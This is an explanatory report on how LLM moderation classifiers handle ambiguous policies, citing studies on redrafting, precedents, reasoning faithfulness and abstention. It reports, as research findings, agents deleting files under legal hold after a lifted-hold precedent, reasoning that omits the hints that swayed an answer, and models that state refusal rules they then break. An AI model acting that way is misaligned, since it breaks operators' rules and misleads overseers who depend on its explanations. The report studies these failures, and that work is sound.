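Newer models may not need canons that only describe ordinary reading. Martínez also gave leading AI models the 180 disputes and found that they predicted the interpretation most people preferred about as well as the judges had. This held after accounting for the models' prior exposure to the cases. If a model already interprets lists and exceptions as most people do, an instruction to do so adds little. The operator still has to decide whether doubt should favour the user, as lenity holds, and write that down, because ordinary usage doesn't settle it.

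## How moderation teams fill gaps with guidance, decided cases and redrafting

Moderation teams were dealing with unclear policies long before classifiers could read them. On large platforms, a small team usually settles the question and records the answer in internal guidance, a collection of decided cases or a new draft of the policy. Individual moderators therefore rarely have to choose a canon of interpretation or guess at the drafters' aims. An operator can give a classifier the same material.

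### Front-line reviewers and escalation teams

Suppose a reviewer at a large platform has to apply the weapons policy to the advert for body armour. The internal guidance may contain a default, such as leaving up anything that no rule prohibits. If it doesn't, the reviewer passes the advert to an escalation team, which can ask the drafters what they want. The team might allow the advert and add the line "Protective equipment is not a weapon" to the guidance. The next reviewer who gets an advert for a helmet only has to apply that line.

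*CoPE* explains why platforms divide the work this way. Escalation and policy teams know the platform's priorities well enough to handle edge cases, but they work slowly and can examine only a tiny share of posts. Front-line reviewers and automated systems make nearly all the decisions, and platforms give the reviewers little discretion. Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance fits this pattern, since only escalation teams can grant it.

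A classifier that replaces front-line reviewers usually can't escalate a post, so it ends up using the discretion that the platform withheld from them.

Platforms write their guidance in layers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes platform-wide principles at the top, then policies for particular products, then detailed guidelines for the annotators who label content. Before relying on a guideline, annotators test it by inventing scenarios and looking for edge cases.

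Meta publishes some of this detail. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in its published policy, of which 1,854 describe the categories of violation and 21,288 explain how to enforce them. Other platforms, such as Bluesky, do not publish the rules their human moderators follow.

### From standards to rules at Facebook

*The New Governors* (2018), by the law professor Kate Klonick, traces the history of Facebook's content policy using interviews with former staff. In the early years, moderators had about a page of things to delete and otherwise removed whatever made them feel bad. This fallback was a standard rather than a rule, and it depended on a small group of people having similar reactions.

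Klonick attributes the change to Facebook's rapid growth in users and posts, the increasing diversity of its users, and its growing reliance on moderators from many backgrounds, whose reactions differed. The company replaced the standard with detailed rules that people could apply without sharing a culture. Dave Willner, now one of CoPE's two lead authors, helped write them. Facebook kept the rules private until April 2018, when it published a version of them.

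Detailed rules still help when a classifier applies the policy, although they may be less necessary because a single model has only one set of reactions. The operator may not share those reactions, and they can change when the model does, as the hate speech labels did in the study by Reiter and colleagues.

### Outside demands for clear rules

Internal guidance can show reviewers how to label the body armour advert, but it doesn't help a seller who can't read it. The Oversight Board therefore applies to Meta's rules a legality test from international human rights law, which requires states that restrict speech to do so through clear and accessible laws. Under the Board's version, a rule must be clear enough to guide both users and content reviewers, and specific enough that the people enforcing it don't have what the Board calls "unfettered discretion".

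Guidance that reviewers can see but users can't may satisfy only half of this test. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes a case in which Meta had an unpublished definition of "reference" for its policy on dangerous organisations. The Oversight Board upheld the removal of the content but found that the definition was too broad and failed the legality test. It told Meta to define the term publicly. In an earlier decision on hate speech, the Board asked Meta to add a clarification to both the public standard and the reviewers' guidance.

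The problem has continued into 2026. Users in India and Brazil posted videos of sexual harassment on public transport to condemn it. According to a summary of the decision in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta should widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness of abuse and give reviewers clearer instructions about them.

The Board can test only Meta's rules, but the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online services generally. Article 14 requires a service to explain in its terms and conditions any restrictions on what users may post. The explanation must be in plain and unambiguous language and cover moderation policies and tools, including automated decisions and human review. The service must also enforce its restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

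These requirements give an operator a reason to publish any clarification that changes what users may post. If the public policy bans "dangerous weapons" and the classifier's prompt adds "including pepper spray", a seller can't learn from the public policy that pepper spray is banned. If the prompt adds nothing and the label depends on the model's prior, even the operator may not know what rule the classifier is applying. The requirements can't mean that a policy must settle every label in advance, because no finite policy can be unambiguous about every case.

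In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models in moderation. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought the plan could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations, but were concerned about language models "effectively deciding" what people may say without necessarily giving weight to human rights. They asked for independent oversight and regular audits based on the models' actual performance.

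The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announces research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It has asked the public how platforms should route posts, when they should send them to human reviewers, and how they should test and audit the models. The announcement doesn't cover how a model should decide a case that the policy leaves open.

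### Redrafting until two wordings agree

CoPE's developers found a way to detect unclear wording before a policy goes into use. Its lead authors, Samidh Chakrabarti and Willner, sell the classifier through their company, Zentropi, so they have an interest in the method's success. They call the method "binocular labeling", and it works as follows:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words while trying to keep the meaning.
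2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions.
3. People examine only the posts whose labels differ. They keep whichever label is more faithful to the policy, then revise the draft to remove the doubt.
4. They repeat the process with the new draft until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9.

For example, a model might rewrite "Users may not promote dangerous weapons" as "Users may not advertise hazardous arms". If a post praising a grandfather's rifle violates the first version but not the second, the mismatch shows that "promote" has two meanings, and the drafters can choose one.

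In CoPE's method, people read the disputed posts and write the revisions, whereas He, Nadeem and colleagues' experiment had a small model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. People who write the revisions themselves are more likely to notice if a new draft no longer means what they intended.

An F1 of 0.9 still leaves some disagreement. If each version flags 20 of 100 posts and 18 of these are the same, the F1 is 2 × 18 / (20 + 20) = 0.90, and four posts have different labels. CoPE's developers had experts settle these discrepancies at their own discretion. In those cases, the final labels reflect the experts' choices as well as the policy's wording.

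The method can also miss unclear wording, because the labels under two versions of a policy may match due to the model's training rather than the policy's wording. If training leads GPT-4 to label pepper spray as dangerous, it will probably flag the advert whether the policy mentions "dangerous weapons" or "hazardous arms". Nobody then examines the advert, even though human readers might disagree about it. The developers define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way, but their stopping rule checks only whether one tool gives the same labels when the policy is paraphrased.

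Repeating the test with a few people and several models that have different priors would be a simple way to improve it. If they all agree under both wordings, the policy is more likely to be clear, though they could still share a reading that the drafters would reject.

### Training on contradictory policies

CoPE's developers used the redrafted policies to train a 9-billion-parameter model. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, they began with a moderately strict policy and wrote four stricter or more permissive versions. For some subjects they then made smaller changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups, which produced about 15 to 25 policies for one subject.

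CoPE's developers labelled the same posts under each policy on a subject, and a post could violate one policy and comply with another. They deliberately gave the model no consistent set of values to learn, so that it could succeed only by following the policy text. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on paired policies under which the same post could also receive different labels.

The results were good on clear policies. The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger general model that is now old.

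| Test | CoPE, F1 (%) | GPT-4o, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |
| Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset | 84 | 84 |

The developers excluded the test posts and the exact test policies from training. But except in the Ethos test, the test policies were variations on the training policies, and the developers had prepared the test labels in the same way as the training labels. The tie on Ethos may therefore be a better guide to how CoPE would compare on someone else's policy.

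These scores are little help in predicting what CoPE does when a policy stays unclear, because its developers tried to give every post one correct label under each policy. They avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, which are facts that are often missing. They accept that very subjective categories may not meet their standard of clarity.

This kind of training teaches a model to follow the text when the text gives an answer, but not which label to prefer when two are reasonable, because the developers tried to remove such cases. Given the original weapons policy and the pepper spray advert, CoPE would still return 0 or 1. The label might come from the prior of Gemma 2, the model the developers fine-tuned, or from a tendency to read prohibitions narrowly or broadly that the training happened to create. To find out, the developers could run CoPE with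 early drafts of their policies and check how it labels the posts that led them to revise the wording.

### How a policy's format changes labels

Redrafting a policy can change labels even when it doesn't make the policy clearer. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this on 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as belonging to a category such as hate or self-harm. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled the requests under several versions of the same policy.

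One version of the policy was structured with bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was verbose, and one changed only the punctuation. Palla and colleagues found that the structured version gave the highest accuracy and the verbose one the lowest. Putting the policy into a data format such as XML or JSON also changed the results.

The concise version and the one with altered punctuation had almost the same accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%. But they did better on different categories, and the model sometimes labeled the same request differently depending on the version. Two versions can be equally accurate and still produce different labels for many requests. If each gets 79 of 100 requests right but they make mistakes on entirely different ones, their labels differ on 42 requests.

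Tidying up a policy can therefore change how the classifier labels content. An operator who turns the weapons policy into a bulleted list might find that the classifier now allows pepper spray, although nobody decided to allow it. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several formats and keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to the prompt and the reason for it. The record would help an operator trace a change in labels to an edit, though it wouldn't show why the edit had that effect.

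In another test, they added the facts and examples that drafters might accumulate over time. Accuracy rose on average, though the gain varied by category. This fits the usual practice of extending guidance as new cases appear. Together with the poor result for the verbose version, it suggests that adding information helps more than adding words.

Palla and colleagues also see a risk that people writing policies for a model may come to prefer rules it applies consistently, even when those rules don't match the policy's aims. A ban on posts that mention a price is easier to apply than a ban on promoting weapons, but it would miss a post giving away a gun and catch a news report on rifle prices.

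### Rules and decided cases on Bluesky

A precedent is a decided case that someone uses to decide a new one. Instead of defining "dangerous weapon", an operator could show the classifier past adverts and whether moderators removed or allowed each one.

Majumdar and colleagues compare the two approaches to legal traditions. Civil law relies mainly on codified rules, and common law gives more weight to earlier rulings. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, tests both on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, in four sets of 1,000:

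- random posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations, which the researchers expected to be safe

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.81), and a third settled their disagreements. They found that Bluesky's own system had missed policy violations in 34.6% of the unlabelled lookalikes.

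For the rule-based approach, the researchers varied how much of the policy each model received. The shortest version had 242 words and only described the labels. A second part added 1,574 words of Bluesky's guidelines, which give the reasons for the rules. A third added 1,198 words on what each label covers and excludes. For example, the short description of "rude" mentions crude language, while the details exempt swearing that is aimed at a situation rather than a person.

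On random posts, models given only label descriptions had high flagging rates. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved those rates, bringing them closer to the annotators' rate, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules helped every model and took fewer words than the reasons, which helped only some. If a classifier flags too much, a list of exceptions may therefore help more than a statement of purpose.

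The researchers, rather than Bluesky, produced the detailed rules. They had Claude Sonnet draft them from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses, and added phrases from a Bluesky report for labels that people apply, such as "rude". They also wrote the annotators' codebook, which, like the detailed rules, treats swearing at nobody in particular as safe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models rules similar to the ones the annotators followed.

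In the approach based on decided cases, the researchers gave each model the short label descriptions, ten posts to which Bluesky had applied each label, and ten safe posts. They chose these examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by how closely they resembled the post under review. The table shows F1 with the full policy and with typical examples.

| Posts | Violations according to the annotators (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, rules | Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | Gemma 4, rules | Gemma 4, examples |
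|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unlabelled lookalikes | 34.6 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Neither model flagged any of the posts from verified organisations. On random posts, Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed 88% of the violations.

Gemini did about as well with rules as with examples. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 amounts to roughly one extra false alarm in 1,000 posts. The high scores in the second row are not very informative, since a program that flagged all of those posts would score 0.91. Most other open models did worse with examples than with the full policy. Because the examples often included images, Gemma 4 processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly with them, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much.

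Existing guard models did not do better. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, against 0.44 for the researchers' baseline, a general model. Shieldstral scored 0.13 and flagged 34% of the random posts.

### Why similar cases caused false alarms

Similar cases were the worst choice of example for the models, although a lawyer looking for a precedent would usually want the most similar case. Across ten models, 13.6% of safe random posts were wrongly flagged with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. False alarms for rudeness more than doubled, from 523 to 1,247.

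Majumdar and colleagues suggest that examples similar to the post being classified led models to match surface features such as particular words. The choice of examples probably made this more likely, because the violating ones came from millions of labelled posts by all sorts of users, while the safe ones came from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities. If an ordinary user posted a joke containing swear words, the most similar violating examples would probably be other posts with swear words, and the safe examples might be university announcements.

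The models therefore saw few posts that looked like violations but were not. In law, such cases are often the most useful, because they show where a rule stops applying. An operator using precedents for the weapons policy might pair a removed advert for a hunting knife with an approved advert for a chef's knife, and explain why the labels differ. ModerationBench did not test such pairs.

Following precedents also repeats old mistakes. The annotators judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe under Bluesky's own definitions. A model that learned from a similar collection would sometimes follow a moderator's error as precedent.

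### When models and judges disagree about the policy

Two models given the same policy can rely on different parts of it. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to explain their labels for the posts that Bluesky had moderated, and to quote the parts of the policy that supported those labels. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%.

The two models tended to cite the same rules when they gave the same label. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 when their labels matched and 0.58 when they differed. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The models quoted the rules only after choosing a label, so the quotations may justify the labels rather than explain how the models reached them.

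Two of the researchers then judged the disputes independently. For each one, they could prefer Gemma's decision, Qwen's, both or neither. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on whether each model had good support in the policy for its own decision. They agreed on the better decision in only 40% of the disputes over rude and safe posts.

The same team had reached a kappa of 0.81 when labelling the whole benchmark. The two figures come from different tasks, but the drop is unsurprising because most posts are easy, and the posts models disagree on are likely to include many of the hard ones. Disagreement between models can thus help an operator find cases that the policy doesn't settle, but it can't find all of them, since two models with similar priors may agree on a case that people disagree on.

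The low agreement also limits what a benchmark can establish about such posts. If two careful readers can't agree which model is right, marking one model wrong mostly shows that it differs from the reference label. The judges were researchers rather than Bluesky's moderators, who might have agreed more often because they share training and unpublished rules.

### How a correct decision can mislead

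Even a correct precedent can lead a model to a wrong decision. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that handle a queue of requests, such as deleting files or issuing refunds. In one task, the agent must not delete a file under a legal hold, an order to preserve it as possible evidence.

The researchers gave each model two versions of a ten-item queue. In one version, the third item was a file whose legal hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct. In the other, the third item was an ordinary file. The seventh item was always a file under an active legal hold. If a model judged each file separately, the third item would not affect its decision on the seventh.

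All 13 models committed violations more often after the precedent, a file whose hold had been lifted, than after the ordinary file, though the difference was not statistically clear for two of them. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning avoided a violation in 94.5% of runs with the ordinary file but 47.1% with the precedent. That rate fell from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 100% to 98.9% for the larger Qwen3.8-27B.

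To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the record of what the model had done. When they replaced the earlier deletion with a skip, the model also became more likely to skip the file still on hold. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. The models were apparently copying their own decision about a similar item instead of checking whether the reason for it still applied.

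The researchers removed at least 87% of the effect by writing each item's status beside it. They point out that this practically gives the model the answer, so it helps locate the error but doesn't fully fix it. They also trained the affected models on queues that paired a restricted item with a permitted lookalike, which brought nearly all of them to 100% without violations.

None of these tasks involved content moderation. The models ran without extended reasoning in the main experiment, and the instructions did not state the rule about legal holds, so a classifier with a written policy might make this mistake less often. A classifier that processes one post at a time also has no earlier decisions to copy.

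The risk matters more for a classifier that labels posts in batches or receives decided cases in its prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a video on how to clean a rifle, which moderators allowed because it was purely educational. A model might allow the gun shop's safety lesson because it looks similar, and overlook the discount code. The operator could record the decisive fact with the label, such as "Allowed because it offers nothing for sale." That could prompt the model to check for an offer, although neither Tian and colleagues nor Majumdar and colleagues tested whether such a note is enough.

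## What the classifier's written reasoning shows

An operator who wants to know why a classifier removed a post can read the text it wrote before the label. The classifier may have used that text to work out the label, or the text may justify a label the classifier would have given anyway, perhaps because of its prior.

Suppose a classifier flags the post praising a grandfather's hunting rifle, and the operator then changes "promote" to "advertise" in the weapons policy. If the reasoning produces the label, the classifier should now write that the user isn't selling anything, and the label should change. If the reasoning only justifies the label, the classifier may keep the label and fit the new word to it, for instance by writing that praise is a form of advertising. Changing "dangerous weapons" to "hazardous arms" would be a weaker test because the meaning stays the same, so we would expect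 the same label with reworded reasoning in both cases.

Even when the label changes, the reasoning may not have caused the change. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. The word "advertise" could change the label through the shortcut, and the reasoning would merely match the result. To separate the two routes, researchers have to alter the reasoning and leave the policy unchanged. If the label never changes, the model wasn't using the written reasoning to choose it.

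### Two rationales for one post

In the hunting-rifle post, the user wrote that Grandad's rifle was the finest gun ever made. Two classifiers might explain their labels like this:

> Users may not promote dangerous weapons, such as guns. Calling a rifle the finest gun ever made promotes it. The post violates the policy.

> Users may not promote dangerous weapons, such as guns. The user is remembering a relative and offers nothing for sale, so the post does not promote the rifle. It does not violate the policy.

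Both rationales cite the same sentence of the policy and describe the post accurately, but the first model interpreted "promote" to mean "praise" and the second interpreted it to mean "advertise". An auditor can therefore rule out a misreading of the post and tell the drafters to define "promote".

The auditor can't tell from the rationales why each model chose its reading, because different causes could produce the same rationale. The first model may have a prior that any enthusiasm for guns is harmful, it may have inferred that the policy is meant to keep such enthusiasm off the site, or it may have learned from annotators who flagged similar posts.

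### The reclaimed-slur audit

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. The same words can then be friendly or hostile, so a classifier has to interpret them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang tested whether definitions help models tell these uses apart and how they change the models' explanations.

The audit used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. The majority's answer became the reference label, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

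Chance and Chang tested four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four language-model moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The baseline was Perspective API, an older service that scores toxicity.

One prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. A second also defined a reclaimed slur as one that expresses "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and a derogatory slur as one that expresses a low opinion of someone. For ShieldGemma, which takes a policy as input, the researchers instead added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only once because these models' output formats don't vary with the prompt.

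Agreement with the community majorities was low, with Cohen's kappa for all three slurs together ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with the definitions.

The test itself probably explains part of this result. Several systems don't output "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so Chance and Chang counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard 3 labeled it unsafe or WildGuard labeled it a harmful request, although none of the posts were requests. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the community, but the first prompt didn't include this assumption, so the models lacked a fact that the label depends on. Most of the models date from 2024,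 and newer ones may do better.

### What the definitions changed

The four general models and Omni-Moderation wrote rationales. When they had no definitions, they often mentioned features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags, or described how people use the word. For the b-word, typical terms in rationales for "reclaimed" included "affectionately" and "playful".

When the prompt included definitions, the rationales for all three slurs converged on its vocabulary. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became typical of rationales for the label "reclaimed", and "low opinion" of those for "derogatory". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in the "derogatory" rationales for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

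The vocabulary alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone who carefully applied the definition and found that a post didn't meet it might also write "this use is not reclamatory". As the audit states, the word counts can't detect negation. The word "positive" was typical of "derogatory" rationales because they noted a lack of positive intent.

The output format is stronger evidence because, at least in the prompt without definitions, the models had to write the label first and the reasoning last, so the reasoning could not have produced the label. The same is true of the rule quotations in ModerationBench, where Majumdar and colleagues also told the models not to describe their reasoning process. Both studies examine justifications, and a classifier that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

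The definitions also changed labels but did not always improve them. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. For the general models, the definitions may not explain the whole change, because the second prompt also included instructions to assume an in-group author and to act as an expert in sociolinguistics.

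ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but this doesn't show that it became better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. The added statement lowered the probability of a policy violation that ShieldGemma gave both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the probability fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

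An invented example shows how F1 can rise this way. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts are reclaimed and 40 are derogatory:

| | Reclaimed posts labelled "reclaimed" | Derogatory posts labelled "reclaimed" | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 67 | 33 | 0.44 |
| After | 36 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 67 | 60 | 0.63 |

A "reclaimed" label is no more reliable than before, and the system now misses eight more derogatory posts. F1 rises only because the system calls more posts reclaimed, and most of them are reclaimed. A program that called everything reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74 on the real posts, higher than ShieldGemma's.

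### Whether a guard's reasoning affects its label

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a small guard model on the same data, one to write reasoning before its verdict and one to give only the verdict. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at Capital One (2026) built a guard model of the same name, which is different from the AdaGuard by Feng and colleagues. They tested it and DynaGuard-8B with and without reasoning on policies that were not in AdaGuard's training data. The table gives the F1 scores.

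| Model | Test | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained by Na | Standard harm benchmarks | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| DynaGuard-8B | New policies | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| AdaGuard (Capital One) | New policies | 86.6 | 88.2 |

Reasoning made little difference to the scores, and longer reasoning sometimes came with lower ones. On the new policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.7% at low reasoning effort, 86.6% at medium and 77.7% at high.

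Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na then trained a simple probe to detect the verdict in the guard's internal state at the end of its reasoning, and applied the probe to earlier states. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard has usually settled on a verdict before it writes the reasoning. A follow-up study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), tested a guard that also reads images. Two separately generated pieces of reasoning led to different verdicts for 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

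These results are suggestive, but stable verdicts don't show that the reasoning has no effect on them. Someone who does the same long division five times should get the same answer each time. The probe is better evidence, although it may partly detect that the content concerns a harmful subject, which is apparent from the start.

Reasoning can also change individual labels while barely changing the F1 score, for example if it corrects ten labels and spoils ten others. Kazemi Rad and colleagues account for both kinds of change when training their model. When the model chooses to reason about a policy, they also generate its verdict without reasoning. The reward is highest if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lowest if it spoiled a right one. An operator could make the same comparison for each post. An unclear post may have no right verdict, but if its label reliably changes when reasoning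 is switched on, reasoning has an effect.

Na's guards also check for familiar harms, which are usually evident from the text. Na expects reasoning to matter more when a policy requires several steps, and found that it helped most clearly on text prompts with ambiguous intent. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning text tends to reflect a model's process when the model needs that text to reach the answer. The clause-deletion test fits this view, since reasoning made a model more responsive to the rule's removal.

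If so, reasoning that works through an exception in a 29-rule policy is more likely to have produced the label than reasoning about whether pepper spray is "dangerous", which a model can decide in one step. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly kept the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but misleading reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. Borderline posts probably produce weak beliefs, so reasoning may change their labels more often but still explain the change poorly.

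Some designs separate the explanation from the decision. The guard in *RealGuard* (2026) chooses a label without writing any reasoning, and a separate component writes an explanation on request. In one published example, that component justifies a wrong label. The developers check explanations by asking another model to predict the label from them, but a persuasive explanation would pass this check even if it didn't describe why the guard chose the label.

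### Whether reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. They often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and the hint doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints about the answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of cases (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

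The rate for gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI derived gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, was 84.9%, but only 16.7% for the hint about an earlier conversation. By a cruder keyword count, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of cases but never in its final answer. An operator who keeps only a classifier's short explanation could therefore lose the most informative part of its output. Young did not test gpt-oss-safeguard itself, and its extra training may have changed this behavior.

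The measured acknowledgement rate depends on the method. Across all the models, two ways of judging the same answers gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study found 39%. The difference may be partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

The model can quote a hint because it is a sentence in the prompt, but nothing in the prompt states the model's prior. The reasoning may therefore mention a prior less often than a hint, though these experiments can't show how often.

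Reasoning can also influence an answer without being faithful. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tracked how confident models were in their final answer after each step of reasoning, using questions that call more for common sense or analysis than for calculation. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

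When the researchers added a misleading hint, some of the imitating models became steadily more confident in the hinted answer as they reasoned, without ever acknowledging the hint. Their reasoning affected the answer but left out one cause of it. The models trained by reinforcement learning were often confident in the hinted answer from the start, even when their reasoning acknowledged the hint, so the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

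A classifier could do the same with the hunting rifle. Its written reasoning about "promote" might really move it towards "violates", while its prior about guns, which it never mentions, determined which meaning of "promote" it considered.

### Rules that models state about themselves

An operator might instead ask a model how it treats a type of content. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether the answers are reliable. Four models described their safety rules for 45 categories of harm, including when they would refuse a request and whether its framing mattered. Mittal then compared these rules with the models' responses to requests, across 47,496 observations.

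| Model | Responses consistent with its stated rules (%) | Categories with no classifiable rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 0 |

In most failures, a model said it would always refuse and then complied. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most consistent, but it gave no usable rule for 13 categories, sometimes replying only that it couldn't share that.

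The questions required precise commitments, which may have led models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would have. DeepSeek-V3.1 also classified every model's rules, including its own, although a second judge agreed with 86.7% of its classifications. And the models were stating general rules about categories, not explaining decisions about particular posts. Still, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found a related problem in explanations of particular decisions. Models gave reasons for refusing content, mostly Wikipedia articles, but seemed to apply those reasons inconsistently to similar content.

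### Testing a rationale

*Position* (2026) describes how an auditor can check a rationale by changing the fact given as decisive and running the classifier again. The second rationale for the hunting rifle relies on the user offering nothing for sale, so the auditor could add "Yours for $400" to the post. If the label is still "does not violate", the absence of an offer probably did not decide the original label.

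The test is less conclusive when a post gives several reasons for the same label. If a user praises a gun and also offers it for sale, deleting the praise may not change the label, even if the praise influenced the original decision. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports the more general objection that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. A classifier could pass the $400 test because it reliably treats sales as violations, and the auditor still wouldn't know why it read "promote" as "advertise".

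To investigate that, the auditor could keep the word "promote" in the policy but change the product. Suppose a second policy bans users from promoting fishing tackle, and a user writes that Grandad's rod was the finest ever made. If the model flags the rifle post but allows the rod post, it applies "promote" more broadly to guns, which suggests that its prior about guns affects how it interprets the word. If it flags both, it probably applies "promote" broadly whatever the subject. The auditor would need many such pairs, with paraphrases of both policies as a control.

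## Leaving a case undecided

An operator could let the classifier return a third output, "the policy does not decide this", and choose what happens to such posts. The operator could then learn that "promote" has two meanings sooner than an auditor who tests rationales, who may find out only after the classifier has removed the post about the grandfather's rifle.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) gave moderation models two outputs of this kind. Besides "yes" and "no", a model could answer "inconclusive_evidence" if it lacked information about the content, or "inconclusive_definition" if the policy didn't cover the case or defined a term inconsistently. Under the weapons policy, the rifle photo captioned "message me" should get "inconclusive_evidence", and the pepper spray advert should get "inconclusive_definition". The researchers suggest sending evidence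 problems to senior reviewers and definition problems to the people who revise the policy. The models abstained in fewer than 5% of cases. The study measured whether these answers helped predict wrong labels, but not whether the models used them in the right cases.

### Whether models notice that a case is undecided

*RuleSafe-VL*, from May 2026, tests this ability directly. It breaks public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries, from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, into 93 atomic rules, the smallest conditions that a reader can check separately. It also records 92 relations between these rules. The table explains the four kinds of relation using invented rules for a site that restricts weapons.

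| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | One rule applies only if a post meets another | The ban on weapon photos applies only to posts that offer something for sale |
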